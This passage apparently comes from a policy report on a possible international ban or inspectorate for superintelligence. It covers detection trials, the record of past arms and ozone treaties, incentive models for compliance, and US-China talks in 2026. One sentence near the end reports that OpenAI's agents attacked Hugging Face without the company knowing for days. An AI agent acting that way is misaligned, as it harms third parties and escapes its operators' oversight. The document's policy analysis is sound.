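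The trial would also have to record false alarms and the time between the first suspicion and confirmed access. If searchers took 250 days to confirm a 290-day run, governments would have only 40 days to stop it. Organisers could test chip accounting by trying to match every chip one factory made in a year to an installed chip. Operators of declared data centres would mix disguised training runs with ordinary work, while a separate team checked whether the inspectors had learned any secrets they were not supposed to.

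If searchers reliably found concealed sites with 10,000 chips but not those with 1,000, governments could have some confidence in a ban on runs of about $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, as long as smaller runs remained safe. They could not yet rely on MIRI's lower limit. If searchers often missed concealed sites with 10,000 chips, Koonin's scepticism would apply to runs much larger than his cloud account could pay for, and any treaty would depend mainly on chip records and informants.

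## Whether states have kept earlier agreements to restrain technology

The case for a ban depends most on how well states have kept earlier agreements, because its supporters want governments to forgo a powerful technology for decades. Under international licensing, governments would give up less but would still have to obey an inspectorate. Koonin argues for regulating how AI is used, partly because governments have broken their climate promises. Writers who think state power will set the limits on AI expect governments to keep a treaty only while it suits them.

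The table compares five agreements, with the year each took effect.

| Agreement | What it forbids | Who checks | Known breaches | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all members but five | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and others | North Korea got the bomb; Libya gave up; Iran faced sanctions and air strikes |
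| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Nobody | Soviet Union | Defectors exposed the programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Making or using ozone-depleting chemicals above shrinking limits | Governments report; scientists measure the air | Russia in the 1990s, Chinese factories in the 2010s | Donors paid to close Russian plants; China shut illegal ones |
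| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Syria; several governments also accuse Russia | Syria lost its vote for five years |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1998) | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind | Nobody | None confirmed | |

### Nuclear weapons spread slowly

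The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, though Israel had probably built a bomb by then too. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states today, with about 12,187 warheads. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea signed but later left. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, so nine is a good result. The treaty was only part of the reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the superpowers also protected countries that complied and threatened some that didn't.

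Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have missed important violations. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while passing inspections of its declared sites, and the IAEA learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Sanctions and negotiations then produced a 2015 deal, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive monitoring. The IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to break the limits as American sanctions tightened.

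Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. Inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since the first strikes, and Iran says talks about their return cannot proceed while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The UN nuclear agency should check such material every month, but it has been unable to track the stockpile for about 18 months, according to a joint statement by four Western governments in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. It also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. In September 2026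 its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

The bombing damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but it also left inspectors knowing much less about it. This is a bad sign for MIRI's draft treaty, which relies on both inspectors and military strikes. A country whose data centres had been bombed might also shut inspectors out.

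The five recognised powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026, and in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed for the third time in a row (Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026)). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a deadlock over Iran. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) concludes that the framework for controlling strategic nuclear arms has collapsed.

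### Chemical weapons and the sites Syria hid

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have confirmed that every declared stockpile has been destroyed. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after its extended deadline.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has unusually strong powers on paper. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the accused member cannot refuse. Blocking the inspection takes three-quarters of the votes on a 41-member council. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The annotated AI treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a weaker inspection provision,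 since a majority of its council would have to approve each inspection.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites. Inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile the following year, but President Assad kept some weapons and went on using poison gas. Russia protected him with vetoes at the Security Council. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

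Inspectors got free access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. More than 100 other sites may have been involved in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's vote (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)). Inspectors had correctly verified the destruction of what Syria showed them, but they could not confirm that it had shown them everything. An AI inspectorate that checked only declared data centres would have the same problem.

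Britain now calls Russia the gravest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accuses Russia of poisoning people with nerve agents and using toxic chemicals against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies such charges. The OPCW is also short of money because members, particularly the United States, have not paid their dues on time, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. The OPCW's director-general warned in October that it might have to cut back its work in Syria.

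### How 50,000 people kept a secret

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its support unit had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues wrote. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents, yet it secretly ran the largest known biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, the organisation at the programme's centre, employed more than 50,000 people, produced anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles.

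In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. The first important defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat began. A rough calculation shows how little a secret AI project might have to fear from defectors. If Biopreparat had 50,000 staff throughout, it went 800,000 person-years without one who exposed it. At that rate, a secret project with 500 staff would expect to wait

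$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 16}{500} = 1{,}600 \text{ years}.$$

One case cannot give a reliable rate. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad. But a secret AI project in an authoritarian state could operate under the same conditions, so the rewards and asylum Scher proposes for whistleblowers might not be enough.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' confidential information. Its ambassador also objected that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of their data centres.

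### Ozone and blinding lasers

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have cut their production and use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98%. The protocol restricted members' trade in these chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Richer members also set up a fund, now worth several billion dollars, to help poorer ones switch. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest could profit from selling replacements.

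Governments still had to deal with violations. Russia could not meet its 1996 deadline, and foreign donors paid to close its factories by the end of 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The ozone layer could recover from several years of violations. Training an AI model releases nothing that a monitoring station on another continent could measure, and people might not recover from a superintelligence that was uncontrolled for that long.

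The laser protocol is closer to a ban on superintelligence in one respect, because governments agreed to it before the weapon was in wide use. In 1995 a Chinese state company was already offering a blinding laser for export, and the Pentagon cancelled a similar American weapon that year. The annotated treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the protocol as a precedent for preventing a dangerous new technology. But the protocol forbids only use and transfer, so armies may legally develop and store blinding lasers. Armies also gave up very little, because they had many other ways to disable enemy soldiers. No violation by a member has been publicly confirmed, but nobody inspects members for compliance.

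### Has a major power given up something it needed?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would have no real precedent.

They argue that the biological ban is not a counterexample, because germs could spread to the attacker's own side and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. They quote British analysts who thought biological weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The Soviet Union had the megaton bomb too but still put 50,000 people to work on biological weapons, so its leaders evidently did not think nuclear weapons could fully replace them. This counts against the explanation of the ban but supports the broader claim, since the state that valued biological weapons most didn't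 give them up.

The claim could become circular if historians judged a weapon's importance by whether governments gave it up, because no treaty could then count as evidence against the claim. Evidence from before the decision, such as the British assessment, helps avoid this problem.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, later reduced to one. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it restricted only the deployment of a technology that would not have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable. But Article V also forbade both countries to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, so two major powers did accept limits on development. The treaty lasted 30 years. The Soviet Union broke it by building a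 radar at Krasnoyarsk, but admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up anything it could not replace, because each could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate with its own missiles. In the 1980s the Reagan administration also argued that the treaty permitted tests of new space-based technologies. Twenty years after leaving the treaty, the United States had only 44 interceptors meant to defend the whole country against long-range missiles, which suggests the treaty had not held it back much.

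The claim passes both tests. But Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far when they say major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. Wasil and colleagues report that under START I, which limited strategic nuclear weapons, inspectors were permanently stationed at certain facilities and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. OPCW inspectors also watched the United States and Russia destroy their chemical weapons. Major powers have accepted intrusive inspections, but for weapons they could limit without serious disadvantage.

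### What made compliance easier

Five conditions seem to have helped, though no treaty had all of them to the same degree.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A ready substitute | Replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals; nuclear weapons in place of biological ones | Partly: specialised AI could provide some of the civilian benefits, but probably not the same power |
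| Few producers | Chemical companies; suppliers of nuclear equipment | Yes for now, among frontier developers and chipmakers |
| Detectable materials | Uranium and plutonium; gases in the air | Partly: large groups of chips, but not algorithms or copied weights |
| Low military value | Blinding lasers; biological weapons, in British eyes | Only if leaders think nobody could control it |
| Trade penalties | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Partly: refusing chips would hurt most countries, but the United States and China much less |

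The conditions that hold best for superintelligence could weaken as chips spread and algorithms improve. Military value, by contrast, depends on what leaders believe. A weapon that might destroy its owner has little military value, which is one reason Emery-Xu and colleagues give for the ban on biological weapons. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence might destroy its owner, the lack of a substitute for it would matter much less. But Soviet leaders knew that disease could spread to their own people, and they may have trusted their scientists to manage the risk. A government that similarly trusted its AI engineers would have a strong reason to cheat.

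Cheating on a superintelligence ban would also bring a larger reward than cheating on the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually does. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. A government that secretly built the first obedient superintelligence might gain an advantage over every other country. Nuclear powers had another reason to support the treaty because it let them keep their own weapons, whereas a superintelligence ban would not exempt the leading countries.

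### The treaties that don't exist

These five cases are a biased sample, because governments tend to sign treaties that require them to give up little. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, so it never became a treaty that anyone could break. More recent treaties ban landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined them.

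The share of treaties that governments keep could overstate how well they restrain technology, because they may mostly sign treaties on technologies that are easy to give up. Suppose governments consider limits on 20 technologies, ten that are easy to give up and ten that are hard. They sign treaties on eight of the easy ones and keep six, then sign a treaty on one of the hard ones and break it. A historian who counted only treaties would find that governments had kept six of nine, or 67%, even though they had restrained none of the ten technologies that were hard to give up.

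The sample also leaves out restraint without a treaty. No binding global agreement forbids human cloning, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. National laws, professional disapproval and the lack of a strong reason to do it may have been enough to prevent it. But cloning offers no military advantage, so it is weak evidence of how governments would treat a technology that does.

### Did any treaty prevent every breach?

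No inspected treaty here did, and the laser protocol has no inspectors who could confirm a clean record. The annotated draft says nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once". Four countries have built their first nuclear weapon since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty. Four in 56 years is one every 14 years. If newcomers had arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any ten years would have been

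$$1 - e^{-10/14} \approx 0.51,$$

or about 51%. India and Pakistan did not break the treaty, since they had never signed it, and South Africa built its weapons before joining. But a superintelligence built by a country outside a treaty would be just as dangerous as one built by a member. A record that counts as a success for nuclear weapons would therefore be a failure for superintelligence, if supporters of a ban are right about the danger.

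Supporters of an AI treaty can argue that it doesn't have to prevent every violation. Iran has been in disputes with nuclear inspectors for more than 20 years but is not known to have built a bomb, because enriching uranium and making a weapon take several steps that others can interrupt. MIRI similarly proposes low limits so that governments can catch a violator before it builds anything dangerous. How well that works depends on the time between the first detectable violation and the point of no return, which nobody knows for AI.

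Historians could test the claim about major powers more fairly by listing the military technologies those powers have seriously considered since 1945, including those no treaty covers. One group, without knowing what happened next, would use documents from the time to judge how valuable each technology seemed and what could replace it. A second group would record whether governments held back. One clear case of restraint over a valuable technology with no substitute would refute Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim. If historians found no such case, supporters of a ban would need evidence that leaders see superintelligence as a threat to their own countries. The United States and China could provide some by making a small agreement that required a sacrifice from both, such as one to notify each other of large training runs, and keeping it even when one of them fell behind.

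## What a global agreement would need, and where governments stand

A ban and an international inspectorate would both require governments to agree on terms and carry them out. Ferguson's bargain would require only the United States and China to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could restrain a rival before any treaty exists, but they also hope countries will eventually verify one another's restraint. Koonin doubts that governments would keep an agreement on development, so failed talks would strengthen his case for preparing for AI that somebody will build anyway.

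### Who has to agree

Very few states could build a superintelligence soon, or prevent others from building one. The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, and according to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, the two countries together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials.

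An agreement among these six would cover almost all frontier training, since anyone else would need their chips. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because China claims it as its territory and would not sign a treaty that included it as a state. The United States might have to secure the cooperation of Taiwan's chipmakers separately.

Six members would not be enough for long. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, work that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 1,200 in four years, and almost any country could power those. A government outside the agreement could also run a stolen model on far fewer chips. The founders would have a few years to bring in most of the world.

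Starting with a small group still makes sense, because a large one might agree on very little. Chatham House warns that UN talks, which work by consensus, can end with whatever the least willing member will accept. But the founding members should publish the terms for joining from the start. Without them, other governments would have little reason to hold back their AI development while they waited for an invitation.

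No existing group includes all the governments that an agreement would need. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains on 15 November 2026. The ten include Japan and South Korea, but not China, Taiwan or the Netherlands. The G20, a forum of large economies, includes China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, but not Taiwan, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union.

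### Six terms to settle

Negotiators will have to settle at least six issues. The table uses invented examples to contrast wording that governments could easily sign with wording that an inspector could apply.

| Term | Easy to sign | Possible to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Developing unsafe AI | Training a general-purpose model above the threshold, or letting AI direct research on its successor |
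| Threshold | Very powerful systems | $10^{26}$ FLOP, or success in an agreed cyberattack test |
| Who measures | Each country monitors itself | Joint inspectors count chips at declared sites and visit others at short notice |
| What triggers a stop | Countries consult after a serious incident | Training stops within 24 hours of a failed test and stays stopped during the review |
| Who may lift the limit | Countries lift it when AI is safe | Both founders and two-thirds of a scientific panel vote to lift it |
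| What outsiders receive | Benefits for all humanity | A fixed share of chips for supervised research, and seats on the council |

The choices depend on one another. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous work but requires more intrusive inspection, which is harder for governments to accept. A strict rule about stopping does little if one member can easily lift it.

Suppose that each of two governments has a 70% chance of voting to lift the limit when that would be right, and a 10% chance when it would be a mistake. If both have to agree and they judge independently, they lift the limit in 49% of the cases where that would be right and 1% of the cases where it would be a mistake. If either can lift it alone, those chances rise to 91% and 19%. Supporters of a ban would require both to agree, because they think a single mistake could be fatal. But two governments under the same commercial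 pressure might make the same mistake, and then the second vote would add little protection.

Countries outside the race would need something in return for staying out. Chatham House observes that many developing countries care more about getting access to chips, data and computing than about writing their own rules, and that fear of losing access has made middle-sized powers less keen on strict governance. Offering them computing might cost relatively little. Reserving 200,000 chips, about 1% of the world's frontier AI chips, for supervised work in other countries would cost about \$3.5 billion a year at \$2 per chip per hour. That is less than 1% of the \$527 billion that the largest cloud companies would invest in 2026, by an estimate Chatham House cites. But some countries might care more about having a vote, which an offer of computing would not give them.

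### Agreeing on what to forbid

None of the six terms requires governments to agree on how people should live or what an AI should value. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, elections and religion, but in 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences. To do so, they only had to recognise that certain weapons made both countries less safe.

Chatham House is less hopeful, because it thinks that shared values make governance easier and that countries are losing them. It also argues that agreements need a common assessment of the risk, and disagreement about the risk seems the more serious obstacle. A government that values free speech and one that censors the press can both forbid a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP. But they will not accept the same inspections if one thinks such a run might kill everybody and the other thinks it would produce a better search engine.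 Joint tests of models, or joint investigations of incidents, could bring their assessments closer without any discussion of values.

American and Chinese leaders already use similar language about control. Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Each government can accept that phrase while assuming that its own officials will be the humans in control. A ban on AI that nobody controls is compatible with that assumption. If the agreement also restricted how governments may use AI against their own citizens, it would limit what those officials could do, and China might well refuse to sign.

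### When restraint pays

Governments that agree on what to forbid must still decide whether to comply. Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

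Basu sees a prisoner's dilemma in the competition between AI companies. If company B holds back, company A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

Now suppose they sign an agreement, and inspectors have a chance $d$ of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing again. A cheat who escapes notice gets 5, and one who is caught gets 1. Keeping the agreement pays when

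$$4 > 5(1-d) + d, \qquad d > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Inspectors might manage a chance of one in four even with fairly crude methods. But a government might think that being alone with a superintelligence was worth far more than 5. If it puts the value at 20,

$$4 > 20(1-d) + d, \qquad d > \tfrac{16}{19} \approx 84\%.$$

Searchers could perhaps do that well against hidden sites with 100,000 chips, but probably not against those with 1,000.

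With harsher penalties, an agreement can work with a lower chance of detection. If the other members cut off a cheat's trade and chips, so that being caught is worth −4 instead of 1, the required chance falls from 84% to 67%. Intrusive inspection can raise the required chance. If racing alone is worth 5, there is no extra penalty, and foreign inspectors learn enough secrets to reduce the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 3, it doubles from 25% to 50%. More inspection therefore helps only if it catches enough additional cheats to make up for the secrets it exposes. All these figures apply only if a cheat gains no lasting head start before inspectors catch it; otherwise, the required chance is higher.

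The problem changes if leaders fear losing control of what they build. Suppose racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner might not be able to control its own superintelligence. Neither government now wants to race while the other holds back. Each would still race if it expected the other to, since 1 is better than 0. If A thinks there is a chance $q$ that B will restrain, restraint is worth $4q$ and racing is worth $3q + (1-q)$, so restraint pays when

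$$4q > 3q + (1 - q), \qquad q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If each government thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back, both can hold back without any threat of punishment. Inspectors would then be useful mainly for reassuring honest governments, and even incomplete evidence could be enough to do that.

Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. If one racing country is enough to ruin restraint for everybody, each member of a group of eleven has to believe that all ten others will hold back. To think this more likely than not, a member that judges the others separately must be more than 93% sure of each one, since $0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$. This is another reason to start with few members and invite others once the founders have a record of keeping their word.

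Which set of values is most realistic depends on what leaders believe, and their public remarks mostly suggest that they still want to win. Chatham House describes superintelligence as a highly desirable prize for both countries and an existential risk for whichever loses the race. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the model, changing such beliefs could do more than improving inspections. A leader who values racing alone at 20 will cheat unless inspectors are very good, while one who values it at 3 will comply given only some confidence in the other side.

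### What most governments have asked for

In February 2026, dozens of governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi. The declaration was voluntary and set no limit on development, so it would fit in the middle column of the table of terms.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, went further. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. This is the closest a large group of leaders has come to asking for an inspectorate. But when AI crossed a threshold, the institution would only convene states, and the call doesn't specify what they would then have to do.

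The Finnish president's page lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, and leaders of other countries can still sign. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Of the six countries that matter most at first, only the Netherlands is on the list. The Dutch government has more influence than the other signatories because it could in principle restrict sales of the machines that every advanced chip factory needs, but the call contains no request that it do so.

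At the UN General Assembly that week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In his *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre welcomed the calls for restraint but wanted every country to act immediately. He proposed requiring licences before both development and release, making executives criminally liable, halting recursive self-improvement, and excluding companies that fail basic safety requirements. A country could adopt all of this without waiting for a treaty, but only one that hosts a frontier developer could enforce the licences and the halt directly. Most of the signatories could do little more than close their markets.

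The G20 is unlikely to create an AI inspectorate while the United States chairs it. In September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026)). Two days later, IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported that members had agreed on principles to speed up innovation and investment. The leaders' summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026)). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) describes an agenda of deregulation, energy and technological innovation.

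### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China held talks on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

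The summit's results were small: the governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts. The two sides can evidently agree on a text, since the accounts are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "SI" and the Chinese government calls it "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but quotes analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

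Neither the American nor the Chinese government has explained which incidents it would report or what it would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know for several days that its agents were responsible, so American officials could not have warned anyone. For the channel to work, companies would first have to report incidents to their own governments quickly.

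The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told the summit that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI.

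VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Bessent's description might cover an officer who presses a button whenever a machine recommends it. The understanding also concerns the use of AI rather than its development, so a laboratory could train a superintelligence without violating it.

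Trump then told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which carries NPR's report, says he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would happen. He also told NBC that both leaders thought at least minimal guardrails would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which draws on Reuters. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. That account announced no guardrails that would limit development.

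Trump's statements are consistent if he objects to international bodies but not to deals he makes with Xi. He described the guardrails as something for "the two of us", which fits an agreement founded by the United States and China better than the institution in the Finnish call. But neither leader has publicly accepted a limit on what his own developers may build, which is the most important term for an agreement on superintelligence.

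### Chips as pressure and as payment

New American restrictions on AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department had announced them on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has strong ones available because its mines and refineries supply many of the minerals that American industry needs.

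Chip controls could help an agreement by giving the United States something to offer. It could let China buy advanced chips for data centres that inspectors were allowed to visit, and stop the sales if China cheated. In the incentive model, both the sales and the threat of losing them would give China more reason to comply. Trump has instead suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Those sales would depend on the age of the chips rather than on anything China did about AI.

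The offer may also lose value if China learns to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the H200 chips they can already buy under licence because they are trying to build their own, though he thinks they are many years behind. Trump, defending some sales, said that if American companies "are not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". If China succeeds, it will have less to lose from American penalties, and inspectors who count chips in Taiwan will miss a growing share of the world's supply.

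The restrictions also make it harder for the United States to promise anything to other countries. Singapore signed the American-led declaration on supply chains on 15 November, and the next day the United States announced that chips sent there would need a licence. Trump also said that week he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. A government that wants its own share of computing has reason to doubt any American offer to provide it later.

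### Will it take a crisis?

Chatham House argues that a substantial and lasting system for governing AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing would clearly hurt politicians more than cooperating would. It gives two reasons why the United States and China won't accept enforceable terms at present. The American government can regulate its own companies if it chooses, so it gains nothing by limiting its own options. China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training methods.

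The American reason is a weak argument, though it may describe how officials think. US law cannot restrain a Chinese developer, so a president who feared Chinese superintelligence could gain from a treaty. The Chinese objection is more serious, especially for licensing, because an auditor can judge little about a model without examining it. The objection matters less for an agreement that limits the number of chips at each site, since inspectors can count chips without seeing a model's weights.

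The historical record partly supports the crisis theory. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But governments began work on the ozone layer in 1982, three years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

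The events of 2026 partly fit the theory. Within about two months of OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 20 countries had signed the Finnish call and the two largest powers had agreed to an incident channel. The attack killed nobody, but it was enough to start talks. Four months after it, however, the same governments had no common definition of an incident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that fatal mistakes by military AI would recur until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out how such errors might start a war before such a catastrophe occurs.

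Waiting for a crisis is risky if some crises are impossible to recover from. Suppose nine in ten serious AI accidents leave people able to respond. A government that acts after the first accident then has a 90% chance of still being able to do so. If it takes three accidents to persuade governments, the chance falls to $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the share of unrecoverable accidents far lower, and if they are right, waiting is much safer.

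A crisis could also push governments away from an agreement. Bessent cites cyberattacks that use Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. If a Chinese model shut down an American hospital, Congress might fund a faster American programme. An accident is more likely to lead to cooperation if both governments believe it could have happened to either of them and officials have already drafted an agreement.

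### Carrying out a treaty in the United States and China

An American president can negotiate a treaty, but two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, so an AI treaty would need support from both parties. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump has less room to deliver what he promises now that Democrats have won Congress. The new majority might still help with an agreement on AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, though other Democrats may distrust any deal Trump makes with Xi.

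A president can make an executive agreement without Senate approval, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, and Trump has two years left in office. American officials would also need the power to stop a company's training run. No current federal law clearly gives them that power, so Congress would probably have to legislate even if the president used an executive agreement. Companies could challenge the law in court on free speech grounds.

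Divisions inside the administration could make enforcement unreliable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. The November chip rule came from Lutnick's department, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A treaty that used chip sales as both reward and penalty would need one office with clear authority over them.

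China's leaders could approve a treaty much faster and would not face an opposition party, but they might have trouble enforcing it. Factories in eastern China made a banned ozone-depleting gas for years after the national government had promised to end production. Beijing could probably still control most private AI developers if it wanted to, because a data centre with 10,000 chips is easier to find than a small foam factory and the government has more direct influence over its leading AI companies.

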